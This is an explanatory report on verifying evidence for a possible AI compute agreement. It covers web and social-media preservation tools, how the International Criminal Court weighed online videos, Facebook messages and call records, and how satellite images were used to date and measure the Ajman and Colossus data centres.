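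TLS notarisation provides evidence that the server sent the page. An outside notary takes part in the connection, and the analyst and notary each hold only a share of the secret keys, so the analyst cannot fabricate a reply alone. The notary then signs a record of the session. With TLSNotary, a free implementation, the notary can do this without seeing the contents. The joint calculations can require tens of megabytes of traffic even for a short exchange, so the method suits a tender notice better than a video. The government also has to believe that the notary and the analyst did not collude, and the record covers only what the server sent on that one visit.

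### Filings, posts and Bellingcat's Auto Archiver

Company filings are often easier to defend than web pages, because an official register keeps its own copy. EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database, gives every filing a permanent number. Companies normally correct a filing by adding an amendment, which leaves the original in place. The analyst can save the original file and its number, then order a certified copy if a dispute looks likely. Some official gazettes publish documents with a digital signature, which anyone can check without trusting the analyst. These safeguards depend on the state keeping its records open, and China has removed some of its records or closed them to foreigners.

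Social media posts are harder to preserve because platforms assemble them with scripts, often show them only to logged-in users, and let authors edit or delete them. Investigators should save the numeric identifiers of both the post and the account, since usernames can change, along with any images or video at the best available quality. On X, a post's number encodes the time of posting to the millisecond, so a mismatch with the displayed date can reveal a clumsy forgery. A WARC file made while logged in may contain the login cookie, which anyone who receives the file might be able to use to access the account. Investigators should therefore use a dedicated account and log out afterwards.

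Bellingcat, an investigative group that works largely from online material, developed a free program called Auto Archiver that automates much of this. A researcher pastes a link into a shared spreadsheet. The program chooses a downloader that suits the platform and saves the text, images and video. Depending on its settings, it can also take a screenshot, make a WACZ file, compute SHA-256 or SHA3-512 hashes, obtain RFC 3161 or OpenTimestamps timestamps and submit the page to the Wayback Machine for archiving. It stores the files on a local disk or in the cloud and records their location in the spreadsheet.

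Downloaders stop working when platforms change their pages, so somebody has to maintain them. Anyone with editing rights can alter the spreadsheet, including its hash values, and one organisation typically controls both the files and the log. An AI verification body that used the program would need to send the timestamp tokens to an outside custodian on the day of each capture.

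## How judges at the International Criminal Court have treated online evidence

A capture with an outside timestamp can show that a file has not changed since a certain day, but judges must still decide whether to rely on the file. The ICC in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, has decided this in several cases. Parties have submitted online videos, Facebook messages and phone records, and the judges have had to explain in writing why they relied on some of them.

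### The Court's rules on evidence

Few technical rules bind the judges. Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, lets them rule on the relevance or admissibility of any item, taking into account its probative value and any harm it might do to a fair trial. Under Rule 63 of the Court's procedural rules, they assess all evidence freely and may not make corroboration a legal requirement for proving a crime, so in principle a single video could be enough. The main rule requiring exclusion is Article 69(7), which bars evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights, but only if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence or if using it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. According to the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*, no international rules deal specifically with digital evidence, so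 the same provisions apply to a Facebook post as to a typed letter.

*Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, describes how earlier chambers expected a party to show reasonable grounds to believe a video was authentic when it offered the video. In most recent trials, the parties submit their items, opponents object, and the judges decide how much weight to give each item when they write the judgment. In a typical decision from one such trial, dated 9 July 2024, the judges noted both sides' arguments about relevance and probative value but put off considering them until they deliberated on the verdict.

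This saves a lot of time in a trial with almost 20,000 exhibits. But the parties may wait years to learn which items the judges doubted, and investigators preparing other cases get little guidance in the meantime. Even the final judgment need not discuss every item.

If one side challenges an item's admissibility under Article 69(4), the side that wants to use the item has to defend it, as a 2021 decision in the *Al Hassan* case confirmed. But if the challenge is under Article 69(7), the objector has to show why the judges should exclude the item.

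### Early cases that never tested the videos

The Court's first cases with online material settled very little. In 2016 prosecutors accused Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi of destroying mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali. According to de Arcos Tejerizo's *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, they had satellite images, videos from the internet and geolocation reports linking him to the sites. He pleaded guilty, so the defence did not challenge the videos at trial.

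A year later the Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos from Facebook and other platforms that appeared to show him taking part in killings. A second warrant in 2018 cited an expert who found no trace of forgery in a video. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, and Al-Werfalli died before trial. In *Bemba et al.*, a case about witness tampering, the prosecution submitted four photographs from Facebook. *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze 2025) points out that the judges avoided the subject of online evidence both when they admitted documents and in their final judgment.

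### Al Hassan and the unauthenticated videos

The first useful test was another Timbuktu case, that of Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, who had worked for the armed groups that controlled the city in 2012. On 26 June 2024 a majority of the judges convicted him on some of the charges, according to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024). His lawyers had disputed the authenticity and integrity of several prosecution videos, which nobody had formally authenticated.

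The judges relied on the videos anyway and gave their reasons in a footnote to an 822-page judgment. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) summarises the footnote. A witness recognised where some of the videos had been filmed, and a geolocation expert independently identified the same likely locations. Another expert examined the files' metadata, which indicated when they were last modified. Other videos that had been authenticated showed similar scenes.

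Each of these would have been weak evidence on its own. A modification date does not show when a video was recorded, and similar footage shows only that such things happened. Together they covered place, time and plausibility, and a forger would have had to get all of them right. However, none of them directly ruled out a cut in the middle of a video. Even a genuine video is limited in what it can prove. One ICC judge gave the example of footage that clearly shows a man being flogged in Timbuktu's market but not who is flogging him.

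### Facebook messages in Yekatom and Ngaïssona

The Court's most detailed treatment of online evidence so far is in its judgment of 24 July 2025 against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, leaders of the anti-balaka militias in the Central African Republic. The judges sentenced them to 15 and 12 years in prison, according to Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic* (2025). The record included about 943 items of Facebook material and 104 items of call data. In *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, Irving and Rewald describe how the judges handled both.

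Much of this was not open-source information. The Facebook material included screenshots of posts on users' profiles, but also private messages, which the Irish authorities had obtained from the company at the Court's request. Obtaining the material this way helped the prosecution, because the judges saw no reason to doubt that the files matched what Facebook had handed over and did not need a Facebook employee to testify. An analyst's screenshot of a public profile does not initially have this kind of support.

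Knowing which account sent a message does not establish who typed it. The Ngaïssona Defence's *Defence Response to the Prosecution's Seventh Application for the Submission of Evidence* (2024) warned the judges that people used pseudonyms and shared passwords, and that in one conversation a user left for class and let somebody else carry on chatting. The lawyers added that even a correctly identified author might be wrong or lying. One user had posted photographs said to show anti-balaka fighters outside Bangui in late 2013, but the pictures came from Côte d'Ivoire's crisis of 2010. A prosecution witness admitted writing "silly" or incorrect things on Facebook.

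The defence therefore asked the judges to give a message no weight as proof of what it said unless its sender, its recipient or somebody mentioned in it had testified. The judges largely agreed. They held that Facebook data alone, even with login IP addresses, could not establish who wrote a post, and that an IP address could not prove where the user was. They found that the material had "little probative value" without a statement or testimony from a participant or someone else who knew about its contents.

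The difference between "little" and "no" weight mattered because a message with little weight can still support other evidence. The prosecution used Facebook exchanges this way to back up its account of Ngaïssona's movements and coordinating role. An engineer's post about a new cluster of chips would raise the same problem for the AI verification body. The platform could confirm which account posted it, but the body would still need to find out who ran the account and how that person knew about the cluster.

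### Why the judges trusted phone records more

Call data records list which number contacted which, when, and through which mast. Four phone companies had supplied them, and the judges said that such records can generally be presumed reliable. According to Irving and Rewald, the judges reasoned that machines generate the records automatically in the course of business, overseen by knowledgeable staff. The judges also accepted that nobody can alter the records in their raw form, and reasoned that phone companies have their own interest in keeping them accurate. It did not matter to the judges that formats varied, or that the companies had produced some records for billing and others for litigation.

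Under this narrow presumption, the records could show that two numbers were in contact at a certain time, but not who was holding either phone or that two named people had spoken. The judges allowed the defence to rebut the presumption by pointing to specific irregularities in how the data was collected, stored, formatted or transmitted.

The argument from self-interest works because a phone company has no stake in the outcome of a war-crimes trial. If an agreement limits chip-hours, a data centre's operator has a strong interest in how many its logs show. An AI verification body could reasonably presume that an uninvolved electricity supplier's meter readings are accurate, but it would need a different reason to trust the operator's logs.

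### Claims of tampering and the liar's dividend

The defence also suggested that someone might have tampered with the Facebook material. The judges dismissed this as speculation because the lawyers offered only "mere submissions". Objections based on specific faults sometimes failed too. The defence found inconsistent formatting and wrong time stamps in a collection of Ngaïssona's Yahoo emails, but the judges kept the emails because the errors showed no pattern that affected the whole collection. They weighed the emails alongside testimony about the exchanges.

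The defence had asked the judges to presume that every Facebook message was misinformation unless proved otherwise. The judges refused and assessed the material case by case. Irving and Rewald see this as a way of resisting the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains when fakes are so common that people also dismiss real material as possibly fake. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar approach in a case against Russia, where two versions of a photograph were in circulation. The other side had explained why there were two, and the court held that Russia's claim of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated.

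Defence lawyers did succeed in casting doubt on evidence when they could point to particular contradictions. The Yekatom Defence's *Request for the Exclusion of Fabricated Evidence* (2024), first filed confidentially in December 2023, concerned the charge of using child soldiers. The judges refused to exclude the evidence because they found no causal link between any breach by the prosecution and the allegedly fabricated material. In the judgment, however, they gave no weight to the evidence of four alleged former child soldiers. Heinze describes altered birth certificates, conflicting accounts from relatives, and stories in which commanders took part in events after their own deaths. One dissenting judge thought the inconsistencies were minor.

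The doubts then extended to a charity's lists of demobilised children, because its staff had relied on the same papers when assessing the children's ages. The lists were therefore circular reporting, although they had looked like separate support.

Most items never received this much attention. In its response to one application, the Yekatom Defence (2024) did not oppose the submission of 159 of the 177 Facebook items.

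### Later decisions

On 6 October 2025 the Court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader from Darfur in Sudan. The judges declined on procedural grounds to rely on a Facebook expert's testimony, because lawyers had questioned him about material that nobody had properly introduced. An expert's opinion about a document is of little use if the document is not in the record. Abd-Al-Rahman has appealed (ICC, 2026).

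In their decision of 23 April 2026 on the charges against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, the pre-trial judges said that they could not conclusively settle questions of probative value, because they usually receive witnesses' statements only in writing. A video accepted at this stage may therefore still be rejected at trial. The decision sets out no special test for online material.

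### What twelve judges think about deepfakes

Because judgments contain so little about online evidence, McDermott and colleagues interviewed twelve judges between October 2022 and March 2025. Eleven were then sitting on the court, which normally has eighteen judges. The researchers promised anonymity, met most of the judges in The Hague, and drew their themes from the transcripts rather than starting with a hypothesis. The interviews covered "user-generated evidence", meaning anything ordinary people record on their own devices, whether or not they publish it.

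Nine of the twelve participants already knew the word "deepfake", meaning images, audio or video made with machine learning. Two others learned it from the study's consent form. Several expected to face fakes, and one called the Court "the prime target for something like that". Another thought that phone videos from Timbuktu could not be deepfakes, but that judges would have to be more demanding with material from Ukraine.

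Still, the judges did not expect the liar's dividend to cause much trouble. One said that a lawyer would need a reasonable basis for alleging tampering and could not just stand up and say "deepfake". Four said explicitly that they would exclude a deepfake. The Court has no specific rule against inauthentic material, so it would have to reject a deepfake for lack of probative value. Only one of the twelve judges wanted new rules on admissibility.

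Judges at the court have disagreed about who should prove that online evidence is authentic. One judge put the burden on the party relying on the evidence, and expected testimony in court to support it. Another thought it a waste of time to demand technical proof for every video, especially if the other side did not dispute its authenticity. The 2021 *Al Hassan* decision partly reconciles these views, since the burden it describes applies only after a challenge. It does not specify how much substance the challenge needs, and the judges in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* expected a lot.

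The judges' calm about deepfakes warrants some caution. When one judge raised concerns about them, the interviewers replied that a convincing fake of this kind of video would be rather difficult to make, especially if experts examined it, which may have influenced the judge's answer. The last interview was in March 2025, and video generators have improved considerably since then. The judges also relied heavily on lawyers not to submit fakes knowingly, but this doesn't protect against a lawyer who has been fooled.

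### A mock hearing on an airstrike video

English courts had never ruled on whether open-source analysis could authenticate an anonymous video of a distant war. In February 2021 the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a legal charity, and Bellingcat staged a hearing to find out. Experienced barristers argued both sides before Joanna Korner, who was then a judge in an English criminal court and has since joined the ICC.

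A mock case against a fictional Saudi pilot charged with war crimes used a real video that Bellingcat had found on Twitter. The video showed the aftermath of an airstrike on Sana'a, the capital of Yemen, on 7 May 2018, and then a second strike. Nobody knew who had filmed it, somebody had joined two clips together, and Twitter had removed the original metadata. The defence also argued that the uploader was biased against the Saudi-led coalition and that search algorithms might have hidden material that helped the pilot.

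The prosecution called an analyst, played by a real Bellingcat investigator, who had worked out where and when the video was filmed and compared it with other posts. Korner accepted him as an expert even though he had no technical knowledge of metadata or digital alteration. She compared him to police officers whose practical experience qualifies them to testify about drug prices or gangs.

In March 2021 the judge admitted the video. She said that it had obvious weaknesses but that other evidence established that it was authentic and reliable. She cited the analyst's findings, other Twitter posts about the attack, a doctor's account of the casualties, the damage visible in the video, and the pilot's admission that he had flown an attack that day. She also reasoned that the video had appeared online too soon after the strike for anyone to have made a sophisticated fake. She excluded the voices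 on the recording as unfairly prejudicial and said that she would warn the jury about the video's weaknesses.

The argument from speed is less convincing now that software can generate a video within minutes. A quick upload still makes it less likely that someone recycled the footage later, but it is much weaker evidence against fabrication. The doctor and the pilot's admission are now the strongest items on her list, since neither depends on anything posted online.

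The hearing also tested the video less strictly than a real trial might. Three of the four people who wrote up the hearing work for GLAN, which had helped to design the method being tested. Minogue and colleagues acknowledge that the parties said little about custody of the video between the download and the courtroom. A real defence team would probably have questioned that first.

### The Leiden Guidelines and the e-Court Protocol

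The Leiden Guidelines (2021), which researchers at Leiden University compiled from earlier cases, tell lawyers what international judges have expected of each type of evidence and what to consider before submitting it. The Berkeley Protocol, by contrast, tells investigators how to collect material. The *Videos* chapter of the Leiden Guidelines says that a court may draw an inference from a video only as far as its content supports a definite finding. The *Call Data Records* chapter covers call sequence tables, which analysts build from raw phone records to show a pattern of calls. Such a table is only as reliable as the underlying records, and the party using it has to call experts to prove its reliability.

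The ICC's e-Court Protocol is a technical standard that specifies file formats and metadata fields so that everyone in the courtroom can find and open the same document electronically. The regulation behind it calls for a system that ensures "authenticity, accuracy, confidentiality and preservation". But Quick, in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, objects that the Protocol's metadata fields serve to manage documents and leave out hash values, the log of how a file was acquired, and the chain of custody before the file reached the Court.

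### Does the Court need forensic standards?

Quick argues that the Court's methods of collecting evidence have modernised faster than its methods of authenticating it. Its online portal, OTPLink, opened in May 2023 and had received more than 400,000 files by October 2024. Even at ten minutes per file, one analyst would need about 38 working years to go through them. Quick wants a log for every item that records the source device, the date and time, the tools used, the investigator's name and a SHA-256 hash value. Fuller documentation would give an item more weight, and a collector who could not meet the standard in a war zone would explain why.

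Judges would have to change little to adopt this standard, since it would affect the weight of evidence and not its admissibility. In places, Quick goes further and suggests that a video with no metadata and no traceable history has no probative value. That is hard to reconcile with his own graduated scheme, or with the mock hearing, where other evidence made up for missing metadata. A hash value also would not have settled the main dispute over the Facebook messages, which was about who had written them.

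A strict standard could also exclude evidence from the people the Court most needs to hear from. McDermott, Queener and Simon warn in *Old Doubts, New Doubts* of a "reverse CSI effect", in which courts give almost no weight to material without impressive technical proof. Police forces can supply such proof more easily than a bystander with a phone. The same concern would apply to tips sent to an AI verification body, but not to its own captures, which its analysts would make at desks with reliable internet connections.

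Heinze objects instead that when judges weigh everything together at the end, their findings on authenticity, reliability and probative value can merge into an "evidentiary black box", making it hard for the defence to attack any one step. Irving and Rewald are more positive about the same judgment, and hope that its separate discussion of Facebook and phone data will serve as a template. Both views can be right, because the judges explained their general approach to each type of data well, but a defendant also needs to know why a particular message counted against him.

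De Arcos Tejerizo argues that the expertise needed to obtain and analyse digital material may widen the gap between prosecution and defence, and wants judges to be more active in correcting it. One judge in the interview study imagined a group that receives 15,000 videos and passes 1,000 to the prosecution. The defence would want to see the rest but might have nobody to go through them. Case-by-case assessment disadvantages a poor defendant because the defence must point to specific irregularities to challenge evidence, and finding them takes an expert.

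A small state accused of hiding a data centre could be in the same position. If the AI verification body dismissed unsupported claims of forgery, as the ICC does, the body would have to give the state its original files and capture logs, and perhaps pay for an expert chosen by the state.

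## Dating and measuring two data centres from satellite images

A government accused on the basis of a satellite image can check that evidence more easily than a defendant can check a Facebook message. Several companies photograph the same places, so the government can often buy another company's image from about the same date. Unless the image is forged, the dispute is then likely to be about what it shows, when the structures in it were built and how much an analyst can infer from it.

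The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* addresses these problems at two sites. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, it compares a company's announcements with dated images of the construction. At Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models, it identifies the equipment around the building and estimates how much power the site uses. The author is a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on the research institute Epoch AI's database of data centres. Some of the Colossus figures come from that database, so the two publications don't corroborate each other on those points.

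### What a pixel can show

An image's resolution is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images with ten-metre pixels. A standard 12-metre shipping container has less than a third of the area of one pixel, so analysts can see in these images that land has been cleared or a large hall roofed, but they can't count generators. With 50-centimetre pixels, the container is about 24 pixels long and 5 wide, and the Federation of American Scientists considers this resolution good enough to identify most of a data centre's outdoor equipment.

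Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a sharper image. Epoch AI's *Methodology* recommends pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A fan 90 centimetres across is three pixels wide at 30 centimetres but fewer than two at 50 centimetres, where it may blur into its neighbours.

Recent high-resolution images typically cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Google Earth offers older ones free, but users can't choose the dates, and clouds may hide the site on the day that matters. Analysts who rely on free images therefore often face long gaps between them. For Ajman, the Federation of American Scientists had eight images from May 2024 to November 2025, with none between mid-November 2024 and early April 2025.

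### Ajman's steel structures

Khazna, a data centre company, announced the Ajman project in October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each, for a total of 100 MW.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground |
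| 15 October 2024 | Work has "broken ground" | |
| 16 November 2024 | | The dark line is the start of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Thin metal supports over much of the building, but not its eastern end |
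| 13 November 2025 | | A roof well under way |

The first announcement holds up. Even at ten metres a pixel, the image from the day before shows that someone had started digging.

The claim about steel is more doubtful. The image of 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists concludes that the steel could not have been complete. But builders might have made rapid progress in the 18 days between that image and Khazna's announcement on 21 April. The image of 22 August, though taken four months later, is stronger evidence. If the eastern end still had no steel then, it had none on 21 April either, unless builders had put it up and later removed it.

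This reasoning assumes that "steel structures" means the thin metal supports visible in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else. The company might have been referring to factory-made steel awaiting delivery, or to only one part of the building. But elsewhere the Federation treats the mismatch as evidence about Khazna's credibility and suggests that the press release was optimistic or strategically timed. The images support only the narrower finding that the visible frame was incomplete. An AI verification body would have to ask what a company meant before accusing it of a false declaration. An agreement could avoid much of this trouble by defining milestones visible in satellite images, such as a roof covering the whole hall.

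The schedule is easier to assess. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and the August image shows a building without a finished frame. By April 2025 the company said it would complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026. Epoch AI also mentions a delay at Ajman in its timeline for Stargate UAE, a much larger project that it considers similar.

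### Working out where and when

Geolocation means working out where an image was taken or what place it shows. For a photograph taken on the ground, the analyst picks out things that are unlikely to move, such as a chimney, a road junction or the corner of a roof, and looks for the same arrangement in images taken from above. Alignments are especially useful. If a chimney stands directly in front of a pylon in the photograph, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. The analyst should then check for anything that should be visible from that spot but is missing from the photograph.

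A map's orientation also needs checking. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched a map screenshot from a private military contractor's phone to a spot inside a military facility at Ghiyathi, in the UAE. The map had south at the top, so anyone comparing it with an ordinary satellite image would first have had to rotate one of them.

Sometimes the analyst starts with only a rough area. Epoch AI had read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so it searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. It found some large buildings and compared them with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. The resemblance is good evidence of who designed the buildings, but a permit or deed would be better evidence of ownership.

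Chronolocation means working out when an image was taken. The most reliable method is to bracket it between dated images. An undated photograph showing steel at the eastern end of the Ajman building must be from after 22 August 2025, because a satellite image from that day shows none there. A later satellite image showing a roof over the same steel would give the latest possible date. The resulting date range is as wide as the gap between the two satellite images.

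Analysts need to use the date the satellite took the image, which can be long before its publication date. In July 2024, for example, the Memphis utility released an annotated satellite image of the Colossus site taken in April 2023.

Shadows can narrow a bracket further. The length of a shadow on level ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon. At noon that angle is 90 degrees minus the latitude, plus the sun's declination, the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day. The declination is zero at an equinox and about −23.5 degrees at the northern winter solstice. Memphis is at 35 degrees north, so a wall 15 metres high casts these shadows at noon:

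- equinox: elevation 90 − 35 = 55 degrees, shadow 15 / tan 55° ≈ 10.5 metres;
- winter solstice: elevation 90 − 35 − 23.5 = 31.5 degrees, shadow 15 / tan 31.5° ≈ 24.5 metres.

Most shadow lengths fit two dates a year, because the sun passes through the same declination on its way south and on its way north. A noon shadow of 15 metres from this wall means the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, which happens around 19 October and 22 February. Leaves on the trees or dated images taken before and after may show which date is right, but an analyst cannot tell the year from the shadow.

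The precision also varies with the season. Near an equinox the wall's noon shadow changes by about 16 centimetres a day, so an error of one 50-centimetre pixel shifts the date by about three days. In the two weeks before the winter solstice the shadow lengthens by only about 65 centimetres, and the same error could shift the date by more than a week. An analyst who assumes the wall is 15 metres high when it is really 14 will be about five days out near an equinox. Many imaging satellites pass over in mid-morning rather than at noon, so the calculation also has to include the hour. When the date and time are already known, the analyst can use the shadow to calculate the building's height.

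### Telling the parts of Colossus apart

From above, data halls and many warehouses both appear as large buildings with flat, pale roofs, so analysts distinguish them by their surroundings. Warehouses have loading bays and lorries along their edges, while data centres have power and cooling equipment.

| Feature | What it looks like from above | How to distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | A grey concrete lot with steel frames, metal bars and box-shaped transformers | A switchyard looks similar but usually has no transformers |
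| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks and square air filters | Larger than backup generators |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain, pale boxes like containers, close to the hall | They have no fans, unlike cooling units |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few large fans | The fans are several feet across |
| Air-cooled chillers | Smaller boxes with many small fans in a grid | The fans are distinct only in very sharp images |

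These patterns come mainly from large American sites. The substation may be inside a building in hot countries such as the UAE, and often in China. Some data centres get their power from a distant plant, and a substation beside a hall may serve a different customer.

An image of Colossus from 19 October 2025 shows a hall, three substations, gas turbines and both kinds of cooling. To estimate the power supply, the Federation of American Scientists used the utility's annotated image, which marked a small existing substation as 8 MW and a planned one to the north-west as 150 MW. A third substation, to the south-east, is about the same size as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

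The utility's announcement of May 2025 broadly supports this. The utility said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the small substation and 142 MW from its new north-western neighbour, and that another substation would supply a further 150 MW. But the announcement came five months before the image, so this was not a blind test. The 142 MW is also the amount xAI was receiving through the substation, which may be less than the equipment can handle. Comparing sizes worked here because the utility had labelled one of the two substations, but at a secret site the analyst might have no labelled substation.

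Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. The range is wide enough that it could easily contain the true value, but too wide to help much in enforcing a limit of, for example, 350 MW. The comparison is also uncertain, because 300 MW is the total that xAI had requested from the utility, and the twelve gas turbines visible in October, at 16 MW each, could supply up to 192 MW more if xAI ran them at the same time.

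### Counting turbines and checking the permits

The turbines came to public attention in the summer of 2024. That August, community groups and their lawyers reported at least 18 turbines in a letter to the Shelby County Health Department, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams and colleagues, 2024). They had counted the turbines in satellite images and identified the make of the four largest from a newspaper photograph taken at the edge of the property.

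They could not identify the model of the 14 smaller turbines, so they cited a press report's figure of 2.5 MW each, which apparently came from a social media user's reading of satellite images. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous compilation of documents from the case, reproduces a later table that lists 14 turbines of a 5.2 MW model on the site that June. If the table is right, their count was correct, but their estimate of total capacity, about 100 MW, should have been nearer 137 MW. An analyst can count turbines in images that are too coarse to show the model.

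A photograph taken from a small aircraft on 31 March 2025 shows that the number of turbines had grown to 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation adds that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and had clearly violated them.

The county's records contradict that account of the permits. On 1 August 2024, a county attorney answering a public records request wrote that there were no construction or operating applications for the address. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported the same month that the Health Department had confirmed there was no air permit. The company first applied the following winter, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025), and none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025, when the county approved 15 permanent ones. The Federation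 may have dated this permit a year too early.

| Date | Evidence | Turbines | Permit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Satellite images and a ground photograph | At least 18 | None, and no application on file |
| 31 March 2025 | Photograph from an aircraft | 35 | None, but xAI had applied |
| 19 October 2025 | Satellite image | 12 | 15 permanent turbines |
| 7 April 2026 | County notice | 12 | Request to reduce the permitted number from 15 to 12 |

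No limit of 15 turbines existed when xAI had 35, so xAI had not exceeded one. The dispute was over whether temporary turbines needed a permit at all. Officials said an exemption let them run for up to 364 days without one, but a lawyer for the opponents said no such exemption existed for turbines (Fortune, 2025).

The opponents' legal argument depends on the definition of a "nonroad engine". Temporary nonroad engines can be exempt from the permit rules, but federal law excludes from that category any engine covered by its emissions standards for new sources. Those standards cover turbines that take in more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel energy an hour. Pearson and colleagues put the large turbines at about 155 million and estimated the small ones at about 25 million.

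The county's lawyer said in December 2025 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised the Health Department that temporary turbines needed no permit. The county's pollution board dismissed the opponents' appeal by six votes to one, the Tri-State Defender reported, and the opponents' lawyers complained that the board had never considered the law on its merits. The EPA has since written that it historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, which supports the opponents. The passage was quoted by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation that brought the appeal with a local group. Photographs could not have settled whether the turbines needed a permit, and an AI verification body would likewise need to know exactly what a government had agreed to before calling a count a violation.

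The later count is better supported. The Federation of American Scientists found 12 turbines in the October 2025 image, within the permitted 15. Six months later, Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced a request to convert the construction permit into an operating permit and to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The applicant is CTC Property LLC, at the street address given in the 2024 letter. xAI's name does not appear in the notice, so an analyst who searched only for that name would have missed it. The count of 12 shows only that xAI was within the permitted number on the day of the image, not what the turbines emitted.

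The dispute over permits has continued at xAI's next site, Colossus 2. The company installed 59 gas turbines for it without federal clean air permits, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), which cited communications between regulators and the company.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Its outdoor cooling equipment is therefore a rough guide to the power consumed inside. Epoch AI bases its method on this relationship.

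The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and measures their fans or floor area. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

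IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information, so 100 MW of IT power implies a maximum of 120 or 140 MW for the whole site.

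The image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry's standard three gallons a minute per cooling ton, that flow equals 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW at 4,396 watts a ton. The two capacity figures differ by less than 1 per cent.

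The Omaha result is unusually good. The product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors, and some of the reference values are estimates. The model may be less accurate for new sites.

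Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, so the model can't measure it.

The next step is to turn power into chips:

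Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The overheads cover processors, memory, networking and other equipment that supports the AI chips. For servers without detailed specifications, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would therefore have room for about 57,000 chips (100 million watts / 1,740 watts per chip). If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the number could be from about 41,000 to 80,000.

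Computing capacity depends on the model of chip as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it, taking an H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. If the hypothetical chips each perform 4 × 10^15 of these operations a second, the site's capacity is about 116,000 H100-equivalents. An older chip with the same power draw and half the speed would reduce that to 58,000.

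Satellite images don't show which type of chip a data centre contains. When Epoch AI lacks direct information, it infers the type from its estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into use about three months after sale. This risks circular reporting, because some ownership estimates, including those for xAI, come from analysing data centres. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data to infer chip types.

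It also checks the result against other sources where it can. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing, it compared six estimates, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

### Chips that nobody can see

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to extract the number, type or power consumption of the chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the images cannot show chips, but replies that they can confirm construction and support broad estimates of a site's capacity. It adds that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of equipment the builders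 have planned.

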